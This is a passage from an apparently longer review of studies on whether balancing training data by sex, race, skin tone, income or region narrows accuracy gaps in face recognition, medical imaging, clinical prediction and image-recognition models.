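Hairstyles seem to explain much of the difference in missed matches between men and women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes an experiment in which software marked the face in each photograph. In the police photographs, the face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men, partly because women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. The researchers masked the outer area of every picture, then paired each photograph of a woman with one of a man that showed about the same part of the face.

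After this, white and African American women had no more missed matches than men, and the gap shrank for Asian women. Nobody had retrained the recogniser, which had learned from a collection that was only about 27% female, so a shortage of women in the training data is not needed to explain this part of the gap. The procedure identifies a cause but is not a remedy, because it works partly by discarding information about men's faces.

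Balanced retraining did not remove the difference in false matches. Pairs of different women still got higher similarity scores than pairs of different men. The same recogniser produced those scores, so we can't tell from them whether women's faces are really more alike or whether the recogniser had learned fewer ways to tell women apart. Balanced retraining left women with the same disadvantage, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Face shape doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since matching men and women on facial proportions had no visible effect.

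Makeup has a more mixed effect. In their study of controlled and web photographs, Albiero and colleagues measured how far apart the scores of same-person and different-person pairs were for men and for women. Removing pictures of women wearing makeup reduced the difference in this separation between the sexes by 22% to 37% on three sets of photographs. Photographs of the same woman scored as more alike, but so did photographs of different women, so a fixed threshold would produce fewer missed matches and more false ones. Keeping only neutral expressions reduced the gap less, and removing pictures with hair or a hat over the forehead had no consistent effect.

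### Image quality and exposure

The gender gap depended far more on the test photographs than on the training mix. With the balanced MS1MV2 set and the best loss function, men's lead was 0.04 points on the high-quality portraits, 1.8 points on the police-style photographs of white people and 24.6 points on the celebrity pictures. On the celebrity pictures, the model accepted 51.7% of same-person pairs for men and 27.2% for women. The portraits were so easy that nearly every pair matched, so the gap there could only be small. The gap on the celebrity pictures, however, was at least 14 points with all five mixes.

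Flawed training data can reduce accuracy more than a poor demographic mix. A model trained on VGGFace2 with one of the loss functions accepted only about 0.01% of same-person pairs from the celebrity pictures. Albiero and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on a smaller version of MS1MV2, a collection that other researchers had cleaned by hand. This version had the same number of men and women as VGGFace2 and a fifth as many pictures, but the model accepted 41.9% of same-person pairs for men and 20.6% for women. Albiero and colleagues suspect that VGGFace2 contains many pictures labeled as the wrong person.

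Exposure is a plausible cause of racial gaps in particular, because a badly lit photograph may lose detail in darker skin. *Exploring Causes* describes 150 police photographs of one African American person, many of them overexposed. Software rated most of them as showing light skin until the researchers corrected the colours. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) notes that balancing training data by demographic group does not appear to be an effective way to equalise accuracy, and examines whether brightness helps to explain the gap between white and African American women. If brightness is the cause, better cameras and lighting would help more than adding people to the training set, since training data cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record.

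### Variety within each group

Even when a training set has the same number of people from each group, the images of some groups may be more informative than others. In the single-group experiments by Gwilliam and colleagues, the model trained only on Asian faces scored 71.8% on Asian pairs, while models trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces scored 75.0% and 76.4% on the same pairs. The pictures labelled Asian and Indian in BUPT-BalancedFace tend to show the face larger in the frame than the test pictures do, which may have made them less useful for training. The recogniser also placed faces within the Caucasian and African groups further apart than faces within the Asian and Indian groups, perhaps because the Caucasian and African pictures were more varied.

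Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of adding 12,500 pictures from one group. Adding five pictures of each of 2,500 people already in the set almost always raised accuracy more than adding ten pictures of each of 1,250 new people. A quota based only on the number of people would not count the extra pictures of people already in the set.

Neto and colleagues found that the choice of people can also affect accuracy. They trained a classifier to estimate how strongly each face fitted its racial label, then removed half the 7,000 people labelled African. Accuracy for African pairs fell from 93.4% to 92.8% when they kept the half that fitted best, to 91.9% when they kept a random half, and to 90.0% when they kept the half that fitted worst. For the other three groups, which half they kept changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

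Synthetic faces can have the same weakness. Karpukhin and colleagues found that their generator produced unusually similar faces for combinations of labels that were rare in its training data, and they had to filter these faces out. A synthetic dataset can therefore have equal group sizes but less variety within the groups that were scarce in that training data.

### Errors in the group labels

Some of the people who fitted their label worst appear to be mislabelled, so a dataset with equal numbers under each label may not be balanced. To test how much this matters, Neto and colleagues reduced the dataset to 24,500 people in three ways. When they removed people at random, the gap between Caucasian and African pairs was 3.1 points. When they repeatedly took the group that fitted its label least well on average and removed its worst-fitting person, the gap was 2.7 points. When they let the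 classifier correct the labels before doing this, the gap was 2.5 points.

Label errors therefore seem to account for only a small part of the gap, although the classifier had learned from the original labels and could have repeated any systematic mistakes in them. More drastic selection narrowed the gap. With 14,000 people and the original labels, the best and worst groups were 1.3 points apart, but accuracy had fallen from 96.7% to 92.0% for Caucasian pairs and from 93.4% to 91.0% for African pairs.

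## Experiments with medical images and hospital records

The face experiments suggest that a group needs to be reasonably well represented in the training data, but that its exact share matters less. Medical researchers have tested the same idea on X-rays, scans, skin photographs and hospital records. Their results differ so much between groups and datasets that some researchers now try to predict which groups would benefit from more data before collecting it.

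### Men, women and chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, argued for balancing training data by sex. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), labelled for 14 conditions such as pneumonia. They built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images came from women. Men and women had equal numbers of images showing each condition, so differences in accuracy could not result from one sex having more sick patients. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured how well the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones (AUC).

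Models trained on images of one sex consistently did worse on the other. Even when a sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC across the 14 conditions was significantly lower than with balanced data. Raising its share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference, so using balanced data did not measurably reduce performance for either sex. The single-sex results were similar with two other types of neural network and on CheXpert, a separate collection of 224,316 X-rays.

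However, balanced training data did not make the models equally accurate for both sexes. For some conditions, models were less accurate for one sex even when all the training data came from that sex. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias?*, using the same two collections. They used one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred, and trained models on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. The mix affected accuracy, strongly for some conditions, but usually did not change which sex the models were more accurate for. Whatever the mix, models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men in the NIH images and better in women in CheXpert.

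One suspected cause of the gap was breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image did not close the gap. Weng and colleagues then trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only with NIH test images, regardless of which collection the models were trained on. If the cause lies in the test images or their labels, training on more X-rays of women will not remove the gap.

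Treatment may be part of the explanation. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models in both collections did worse on patients with a collapsed lung but no drain, and on those with a drain but no collapsed lung. The models had apparently learned to rely on the drain, which doesn't help detect a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed yet. If more men than women have drains in one collection and fewer in the other, the gap between the sexes could reverse from one collection to the other. A team could check this by recording who has a drain, which would be cheaper than recruiting more patients.

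Weng and colleagues conclude that the mix of women and men in the training data influences the gap in accuracy between them but does not fully explain it. In some of their conditions, accuracy for women stayed constant or fell as women's share of the data rose, which is the result Alloula and colleagues cite.

### When the other group's data work better

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, studied segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ on a scan. They asked the owners of 13 public collections of abdominal CT scans for patients' details and obtained them for only three, two of which were large enough to use. They trained each model on one sex or one age group (under 50 or over 70), then tested it on both sexes or both age groups. Their main measure was the Dice score, which measures how closely the model's outline overlaps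 a human's.

In one collection, training only on women's scans lowered the scores for men's kidneys by about 6% compared with training only on men's scans. Training only on men's scans did not lower the scores for women's kidneys, and in the other collection it raised the scores for women's left kidneys by 1.25% compared with training only on women's scans. By comparison, training on scans from a different collection lowered scores by up to 11%.

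Čevora and colleagues suspect that greater variety among the men's scans explains the asymmetry. In the collection where men lost 6%, the standard deviation of kidney volume in the training set was 80 ml among men and 69 ml among women, so the men's scans may have covered most of the women's range. This explanation is plausible but rests on few data points. The researchers also made 64 comparisons, about three of which would reach statistical significance by chance, so the small advantage of all-male training for women is less certain than the loss for men. Every training set either excluded a group or consisted entirely of it, so the experiment doesn't show how a 30% share compares with 50%.

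### Removing a group or mislabelling it

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, compared the effects of a shortage of data with those of biased labels. They used five tabular datasets, such as census and criminal-justice records, and two medical image datasets. In one experiment they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another they removed no one and changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, as if doctors had missed the disease. They left the test labels unchanged.

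The table gives the gap between groups in the share of true positive cases that the model found, in percentage points.

| Dataset and group | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
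| Criminal records, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

On the X-rays, mislabelling a fifth of a group's positive cases widened the gap more than removing the group. Wrong labels did less damage when a person's group was harder to predict from the other recorded variables, which agrees with Jones and Glocker's findings on medical images.

These results contradict those of Larrazabal and colleagues less than the paper's title suggests. Removing 80% of either sex from the full NIH collection would still leave more than 9,700 images of that sex, which may be enough. Larrazabal and colleagues also compared each sex's AUC across training mixes, while this paper measured the gap between groups, which can stay the same even if the model gets worse for both. The results are still a useful warning to teams about to spend their whole budget on recruitment without checking their labels.

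### Eleven mixes of the same size

Alloula and colleagues tested many more groupings than earlier researchers had. They first trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They used four datasets: coloured pictures of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each grouping, they ran every mix nine times and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy rises by 10 percentage points as the group's share rises from 0% to 100%.

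Slopes in the three real datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. The next table shows some of these slopes, averaged over the two groups in each comparison, for models in which fine-tuning could change every layer.

| Dataset | Grouping | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.003 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.058 |
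| Skin images | Source of the images | 0.129 |
| Online comments | Mention of race | 0.037 |
| Online comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 |

In the X-rays, a model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But sex mattered a good deal in the skin images, so the table does not show that demographic balance is unimportant in general.

Two common rules of thumb, that scarce groups and those with low starting accuracy gain most from a larger share of the training data, predicted the slopes poorly. A group's scarcity in the original training data was not significantly related to its gain in any of the three datasets. For example, X-rays showing medical devices such as tubes were scarce, but the models did not improve on them as their share rose. Low starting accuracy was a somewhat better guide, since groups with lower accuracy gained more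 in the X-rays (a correlation of 0.52) and the comments (0.93), though not in the skin images (0.06). A team could reasonably use low accuracy as a first hint, but not as proof, that a group would gain from a larger share.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose a different predictor, based on the model's latent representation, which is the list of numbers a neural network turns each image into before it gives its answer. They hypothesize that a group needs its own training examples to the extent that the model already represents it differently from the other group. For example, if the model represents sick men and sick women similarly, what it learns from the men would also work for the women, but if frontal and side X-rays of the same disease produce very different numbers, it would need to learn from both.

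The digit pictures illustrate this with a model trained to tell odd numbers from even ones. The model represented red and green digits almost identically, and changing the share of red ones hardly affected its accuracy on either colour. It represented digits below five differently from higher ones, and its accuracy on each of those groups fell sharply as that group's share shrank.

To measure separation, Alloula and colleagues use total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap at all. They compare only people with the same correct answer, such as sick men with sick women, so that a difference in how common the disease is does not count. If this distance is at most ε, they prove that for two training mixes

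change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

with both changes taken as sizes, ignoring their direction.

The proof relies on the last layer of the network, which divides all possible representations into a region classified as "sick" and a region classified as "healthy". When the representations of sick women and sick men have nearly the same distribution, the share of sick women who fall in the "sick" region can differ by at most ε from the share of all sick patients who do. The same is true of healthy patients, so accuracy for women is within ε of overall accuracy. Between two models, accuracy for women can therefore change by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, accuracy for women can change by at most 7 points.

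The proof assumes a yes-or-no task, the same test population for both models, and a representation that stays fixed while only the last layer is retrained. Low separation guarantees that the mix matters little, but the mix does not necessarily matter a lot when separation is high. The bound is also loose in practice. It usually allowed changes of up to 25 points, and more than 50 in the skin images, while the largest average slope with last-layer retraining was about 2 points. The researchers measured distance one number at a time and averaged the results, which can miss differences that appear only in combinations of numbers.

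The case for the hypothesis therefore depends mostly on the experiments. Separation correlated with the slopes in all three real datasets, including when Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole network or started from scratch (correlations of 0.33 to 0.93). The skin images fit the hypothesis less well. Lesions on the trunk and on the limbs were about as hard to tell apart as two random groups, yet their average slope with full retraining was 0.082. The smallest group in the skin dataset had only 60 test images, and the distance is unreliable in such small samples.

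In a further test, the researchers forced a chest X-ray model to represent groups more similarly. Its sensitivity to the mix disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts, but its overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. A model that has learned less might also respond less to its training data, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

A team with an existing model could use the measure before collecting new data. The team would run a modest number of labelled examples from each group through the model, calculate the distance for each attribute, and balance the new data on the attributes with the largest distances. It could spend the rest of the budget on better or more plentiful data of any kind. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two radiology models that other teams had pre-trained on more than a million images each. Attributes describing how the X-ray was taken had the largest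 distances, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing by view or procedure raised the groups' average accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

Small samples tend to make the distance look larger than it is, so the method will more often recommend unnecessary data for a scarce group than miss a real need. It may still miss a group within a broad category, because a small distance between white and non-white patients does not show that every non-white ethnic group is well served. Like Pan and colleagues, Alloula and colleagues warn that such results could be used as an excuse to neglect marginalised groups.

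### Adding patients from other hospitals

The total amount of data stayed fixed in those experiments, but a hospital that wants more data usually adds another hospital's records to its own. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this with intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital or one of the others, and measured the change in accuracy for Black patients, white patients and a category called "Other".

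The effects of adding data varied widely. At one hospital, added data from any source improved accuracy for Black and white patients but nearly always reduced it for the "Other" group. Adding patients from the same hospital generally helped, but at least one outside source usually helped more.

Tan and colleagues looked for a rule to identify which data sources would improve a model's accuracy for a given group. In simple regression models and models built from decision trees, accuracy did not reliably rise when the added source increased the group's share of the training data, contributed more patients from the group, or came from a hospital whose patients resembled the target hospital's. With a type of neural network designed for sequences, all three rules worked for Black patients but for no other group.

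Small samples could hide a real effect. At one of the 12 hospitals, 42 of 2,529 patients were Black, so a random test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients. One more correct prediction would raise the measured accuracy for this group by 14 percentage points. The tests show that, with this much data, increasing a group's share of the training set does not reliably improve accuracy for that group, but they would not detect a modest average benefit.

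One quantity, mean discrepancy, did track the changes. It is the difference between the proportion of a group that the model labels positive and the proportion that really is positive. Suppose that 10% of a group's patients die and the model predicts death for 25%. Even if it identifies everyone who dies, it is wrong about the other 15%, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85%. Adding records from a hospital with a different death rate can raise or lower the proportion of deaths the model predicts, which changes the discrepancy. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy for minority groups tended to rise when an added source reduced their discrepancy.

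This relationship is partly arithmetic, since the discrepancy equals the error rate when all of a model's errors are false alarms. A low discrepancy doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can predict the right number of deaths but for the wrong patients. A team can calculate the discrepancy a new source would produce only after obtaining the source's data and retraining the model, so the measure can help in choosing among available datasets but not in planning new data collection.

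Calibration addresses the same problem after training by adjusting a model's scores so that, for example, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. In principle it complements new data, because extra patients can help a model distinguish high risk from low risk, and calibration can correct for the outcome rates among those patients. Tan and colleagues fitted it on 200 further patients from the same sources as the training data. They conclude that adding data and calibrating together generally works best, but their averages only partly support this.

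| Change in accuracy (points) | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best source, no calibration | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best source, calibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median source, no calibration | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median source, calibrated | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst source, no calibration | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst source, calibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

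The combination was better in every comparison only for white patients. They were the majority at 11 of the 12 hospitals, so an adjustment fitted to 200 patients probably suited them best. For the other two groups, calibration made results worse when the source was badly chosen. The table has no row for calibration without added data, so it cannot show whether the combination is better than calibration alone. The "best source" figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best source using the test results.

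### Collecting more data or changing the target

Gulamali and colleagues use learning curves to decide what to do before a large collection begins. Their method, AEquity, is the check that identified health costs as a poor target. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct each group's data, using samples of increasing size, and estimates from the shape of the error curve how many examples the group requires. A higher score means that a group is harder to learn. The scores lead to one of three recommendations:

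- If the groups' scores differ clearly for the same target, the target may mean different things for each group, and the team should look for one with a smaller difference.
- If combining the groups does not raise the score, the team should collect equal numbers from each.
- If combining them does raise it, the team should concentrate on the group with the higher score.

Gulamali and colleagues calculated the scores from 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from white patients, and then used the scores to assemble a set of 30,000 images. The gap in AUC between the two groups shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the condition. For partial lung collapse, AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. For consolidation, in which fluid fills part of the lung, the gap shrank through levelling down, as AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black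 patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients. The 96.5% reduction was for an enlarged heart, where the gap was only about one point of AUC to begin with.

There was less room for improvement with the vision transformer, a newer type of network. For four of the nine conditions, AEquity recommended the same mix as ordinary sampling. The clearest improvement was for pneumonia in Black patients, from 0.771 to 0.784. AEquity recommended equal numbers of men and women, in agreement with Larrazabal and colleagues.

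A third test, on a US health survey, used AEquity to choose both the target and the sample for predicting deaths. The racial gap in AUC shrank by up to 80%. However, the published scores were 7.0 for white people and 6.6 for Black people. Under the third recommendation, those scores would favour collecting data from white people, but the researchers prioritised Black people. Unless the scores contain a misprint, the improvement is poor evidence for that part of the method.

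In all these tests, as in the simulations described earlier, "collection" meant drawing more records from an existing archive. People who never reached a hospital may have more advanced disease or different conditions, and resampling an archive cannot show how much a model would learn from their data.

### Skin disease on darker skin

Public archives of skin images contain mostly light skin and suspected cancers. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be lower for darker skin and fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphones. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested a general chatbot released in 2024 on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The chatbot recognised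 melanoma less accurately on medium and dark skin than on light skin.

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 biopsy-confirmed images covering light, medium and dark skin. The AUC of leading models was 29% to 40% lower on DDI than in their developers' own tests. Both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. Training methods designed to correct such biases could not do so without diverse images, which is expected because these methods add no new information.

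*DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced the skin-tone gap in models trained on a large public archive, and found that fine-tuning on diverse images narrowed it. The models also did worse when a lesion's colour was close to that of the surrounding skin, and fine-tuning narrowed this gap too. These results are encouraging for targeted sampling, though neither gap closed completely. The fine-tuning and test images came from the same small collection, so some of the improvement may not carry over to another clinic's cameras and patients.

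A higher AUC also does not necessarily mean better care. Like the X-ray and intensive care experiments, these tests used stored data from patients whose diagnosis or outcome was already known. Nobody followed patients to see whether a fine-tuned model led to earlier treatment of melanoma or fewer needless biopsies. These effects depend partly on the threshold a clinic chooses and on whether its doctors act on the result.

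Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate two possible causes of the shortfall, skin tone and the mix of diseases. A clinic with many dark-skinned patients may also see more eczema and fungal infections than the cancer-focused archives contain. The researchers kept four pre-trained models fixed and trained a simple classifier on each one's representations. For a model specialised in skin cancer, balanced accuracy was 62% on familiar cancer images and 21% on a collection dominated by other conditions, where guessing among the seven categories would score 14%. On DDI, where the mix of diseases was similar across skin tones, the four models' accuracy differed by 10 to 18 points between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The cancer model was least accurate for the lightest group, and a general-purpose model was least accurate for the darkest.

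The large drop on unfamiliar diseases is convincing, but the skin-tone comparison is weak. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. With so few, chance would produce a difference of roughly 10 points between the best and worst of three groups even if a model performed equally well on all of them, so the test could easily miss a real disadvantage for dark skin.

Other evidence also suggests that disease mix matters. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) reports that a model reached dermatologist-level accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset after its developers adjusted it to the expected mix of conditions. Kunwor and colleagues found that about ten labelled images per disease category were enough to adapt the two models pre-trained on broad dermatology data, but not the cancer model. For a clinic with a small budget,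 this suggests starting from a broadly trained model and labelling a few examples of each condition its patients have, across the full range of their skin tones.

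## Experiments with images from more countries and income levels

Image classifiers recognise household objects less accurately in poorer homes and in countries outside Europe and North America. Training on pictures from more places usually helps. But the new pictures tend to differ from the old ones in style as well as origin, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from their origin.

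### Household objects in richer and poorer homes

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in people's homes, taken to show how people live at different income levels. Each photograph is tagged with the country and the household's monthly income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six object recognisers on 20,455 photographs from an early version of the collection, which covered 264 homes in 54 countries. Five of the recognisers were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a model trained only on public data. A human annotator judged an answer correct if any of the recogniser's top five labels matched the object.

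Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for homes with more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. Some objects look different from home to home. For example, several systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food. Other objects appear in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom.

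Because income is correlated with country, DeVries and colleagues repeated the analysis on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so country does not fully explain the differences. The figures for single countries are less reliable because the collection had about five homes per country on average, and photographs from the same home share its lighting and furnishings.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so a "refrigerator" in a poorer home may be a pot that keeps food cool. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used software to name the object in each picture, and on average the name did not match the label in 38% of pictures. One picture from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" showed charcoal, which some people use to clean their teeth. The 38% figure is approximate because another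 model judged the mismatches and may have counted some differences in wording as mismatches.

Nwatu and colleagues then searched the collection by function instead of name, for example "an object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed". They used CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, and measured how many of the right pictures it found. The gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points, and by 11 points with a newer model, SigLIP 2. But CLIP found fewer of the right pictures overall, so some of the narrowing came from worse results for richer homes. Searching by name and function together worked better, and results improved markedly for poorer homes while worsening slightly for richer ones. The models were not retrained, so narrowing this part of the gap does not require new training pictures.

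### Replacing web pictures with commissioned photographs

For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people to take new photographs instead of downloading existing ones. More than 4,500 people contributed 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. They used a phone app and photographed up to three different examples of each object. The object had to be well lit, in the foreground and fill at least a quarter of the frame. Few people sent pictures of stoves until the instructions explained that any electric, gas or induction cooking surface would count.

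The researchers chose objects for GeoDE because they seemed to look different from region to region. One of their methods was to train a model on every region except one and see which objects it recognised poorly in the missing region. GeoDE therefore probably overstates how much a typical object varies. On the finished dataset, CLIP correctly recognised 85.8% of images from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. The gap was much larger for some objects, such as fences, where CLIP recognised 88% in Europe and 60% in Africa.

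To test GeoDE as training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept a pre-trained network fixed and trained two versions of a simple classifier on its output. They trained one on 38,353 ImageNet images and the other on the same number of images, 29,820 of them from GeoDE. The table shows each version's accuracy on GeoDE images that neither had seen.

| Region | ImageNet only (%) | Mostly GeoDE (%) | Gain (points) |
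|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7 | 86.7 | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3 | 86.5 | 19.2 |
| Americas | 68.6 | 89.1 | 20.5 |
| West Asia | 69.4 | 88.2 | 18.8 |
| Europe | 69.9 | 90.0 | 20.1 |
| Average | 66.9 | 87.8 | 20.9 |

The gain was almost as large on pictures from Europe as on those from Africa, and larger than on those from West or Southeast Asia, although ImageNet already has plenty of European pictures. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the training and test pictures sharing a style. Both sets of GeoDE pictures are phone photographs that people took following the same instructions, and software could tell GeoDE pictures from ImageNet ones with 96% accuracy.

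If Europe's gain measures the effect of style, geography can account for only about 4 of the 24 points gained on African pictures. Even that extra gain disappears when improvement is measured as the share of errors removed, because the new training set removed 67% of the errors on European pictures and 64% on African ones. The gap between the two error rates therefore halved in percentage points, but the ratio of the African rate to the European rate rose slightly.

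### Separating place from style

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested both classifiers on Dollar Street, whose photos were taken by different photographers using different methods. Average accuracy on the 13 objects that Dollar Street shares with GeoDE rose from 60% to 69%, less than half the gain on GeoDE. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures and from 49% to 65% for hand soap, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins, from 89% to 85% for stoves and from 80% to 78% for medicine. The unweighted average across the 13 objects rises by only 7 points, so the published averages probably give more weight to objects with more pictures.

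This is better evidence of a real benefit than the GeoDE scores, although similar image style may still explain part of the gain, since both collections show ordinary objects in use and web pictures often do not. The results are also not split by income or region, so they can't show whether the worst-served homes gained most.

The other check added GeoDE pictures from one region at a time. For Africa, for example, the researchers started with the ImageNet set, swapped in African pictures, and measured accuracy on African and European pictures. The European pictures served as a control, because African pictures could improve accuracy on them through style but should teach the model less about European objects. Accuracy rose on both, but more on the African pictures. The other regions showed the same pattern, and accuracy was still rising when the pictures ran out. This is the study's clearest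 sign that where a picture is taken matters, not just its style.

Spices, dustbins and cleaning equipment were among the five kinds of object whose recognition improved most, whichever of the tested regions supplied the pictures. This suggests that ImageNet's examples of these objects are poor for all of the regions. Religious buildings were in the top five only for East Asia, where many are temples and monasteries.

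In a further experiment, a classifier needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to do as well on Dollar Street as one trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures. On GeoDE, a classifier trained on all 4,788 available Dollar Street pictures did worse than one trained on 250 GeoDE pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues take this as a sign that each GeoDE picture is more useful. The results also mean that one training picture from the dataset used for testing was as useful as at least 12 from the other, even though both datasets are geographically diverse. A team that knows what cameras and conditions its users will have should probably collect its training pictures under those conditions.

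### English captions or the whole web

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web images, far more than anyone could commission. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. Training makes the two lists similar for matching pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. To classify a new image, the model compares it with a short text for each possible label and picks the closest.

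Developers often keep only the image-caption pairs with English captions. DeVries and colleagues had already suspected that English search terms skew image collections, because searching Flickr for "wedding" in Hindi brings up very different pictures from the same search in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of the English filter directly by training models on English pairs only, on pairs from the whole web, and on the same worldwide pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models of each kind, and each model processed 10 billion pairs with the same amount of computing.

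| Test | English only (%) | Worldwide (%) | Worldwide, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. On Dollar Street, it correctly labelled 29.9% of pictures from homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on worldwide data with translated captions narrowed the gap to 27.4 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 2 points. Accuracy fell for pictures from North America and Europe and rose for those from Africa and South America. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from worse results for richer homes, though average accuracy on Dollar Street went up.

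Translation made a large difference. Without it, the worldwide data improved accuracy on Dollar Street by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The test labels were all in English, so a model that had learned about an object from Indonesian captions may not have connected it with the English word. Adding pictures from more countries may do little for a group if the model can't link them to the words its users or testers use.

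The results also depend on the test. On a collection with captions in 36 languages, the three kinds of model did not differ significantly when the captions were in English or translated into it, so a developer who relied on this test would have seen no reason to drop the English filter. Pouget and colleagues looked through the collection's pictures and concluded that tourists probably took most of those from non-Western countries. Naggita and colleagues found the same pattern on Flickr.

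Pouget and colleagues propose training on worldwide data first, then for a shorter time on English pairs. The table compares this with the alternatives, using translated captions throughout.

| Training data | Landmarks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English throughout | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Worldwide throughout | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
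| Mixed, five parts English to one part worldwide | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Mixed, equal parts | 48.3 | 69.7 |

Finishing with a short English phase restored the ImageNet score and kept about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. The reverse order gave a similar landmark score but scored almost 2 points lower on ImageNet. Mixing the data from the start did at least as well as the proposed remedy, but it requires training a new model, which takes more than 12 times as much compute as adding a short English phase to an existing one. These comparisons cover only landmarks and ImageNet, so they do not show how much of the reduction in the income gap would remain after the English phase.

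### A hundred billion pairs

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested whether more data would help without selecting images by place. They gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, without filtering for language or quality, and drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained every model on 100 billion pairs, counting repeats, so each pair in the smaller sets was used 10 or 100 times.

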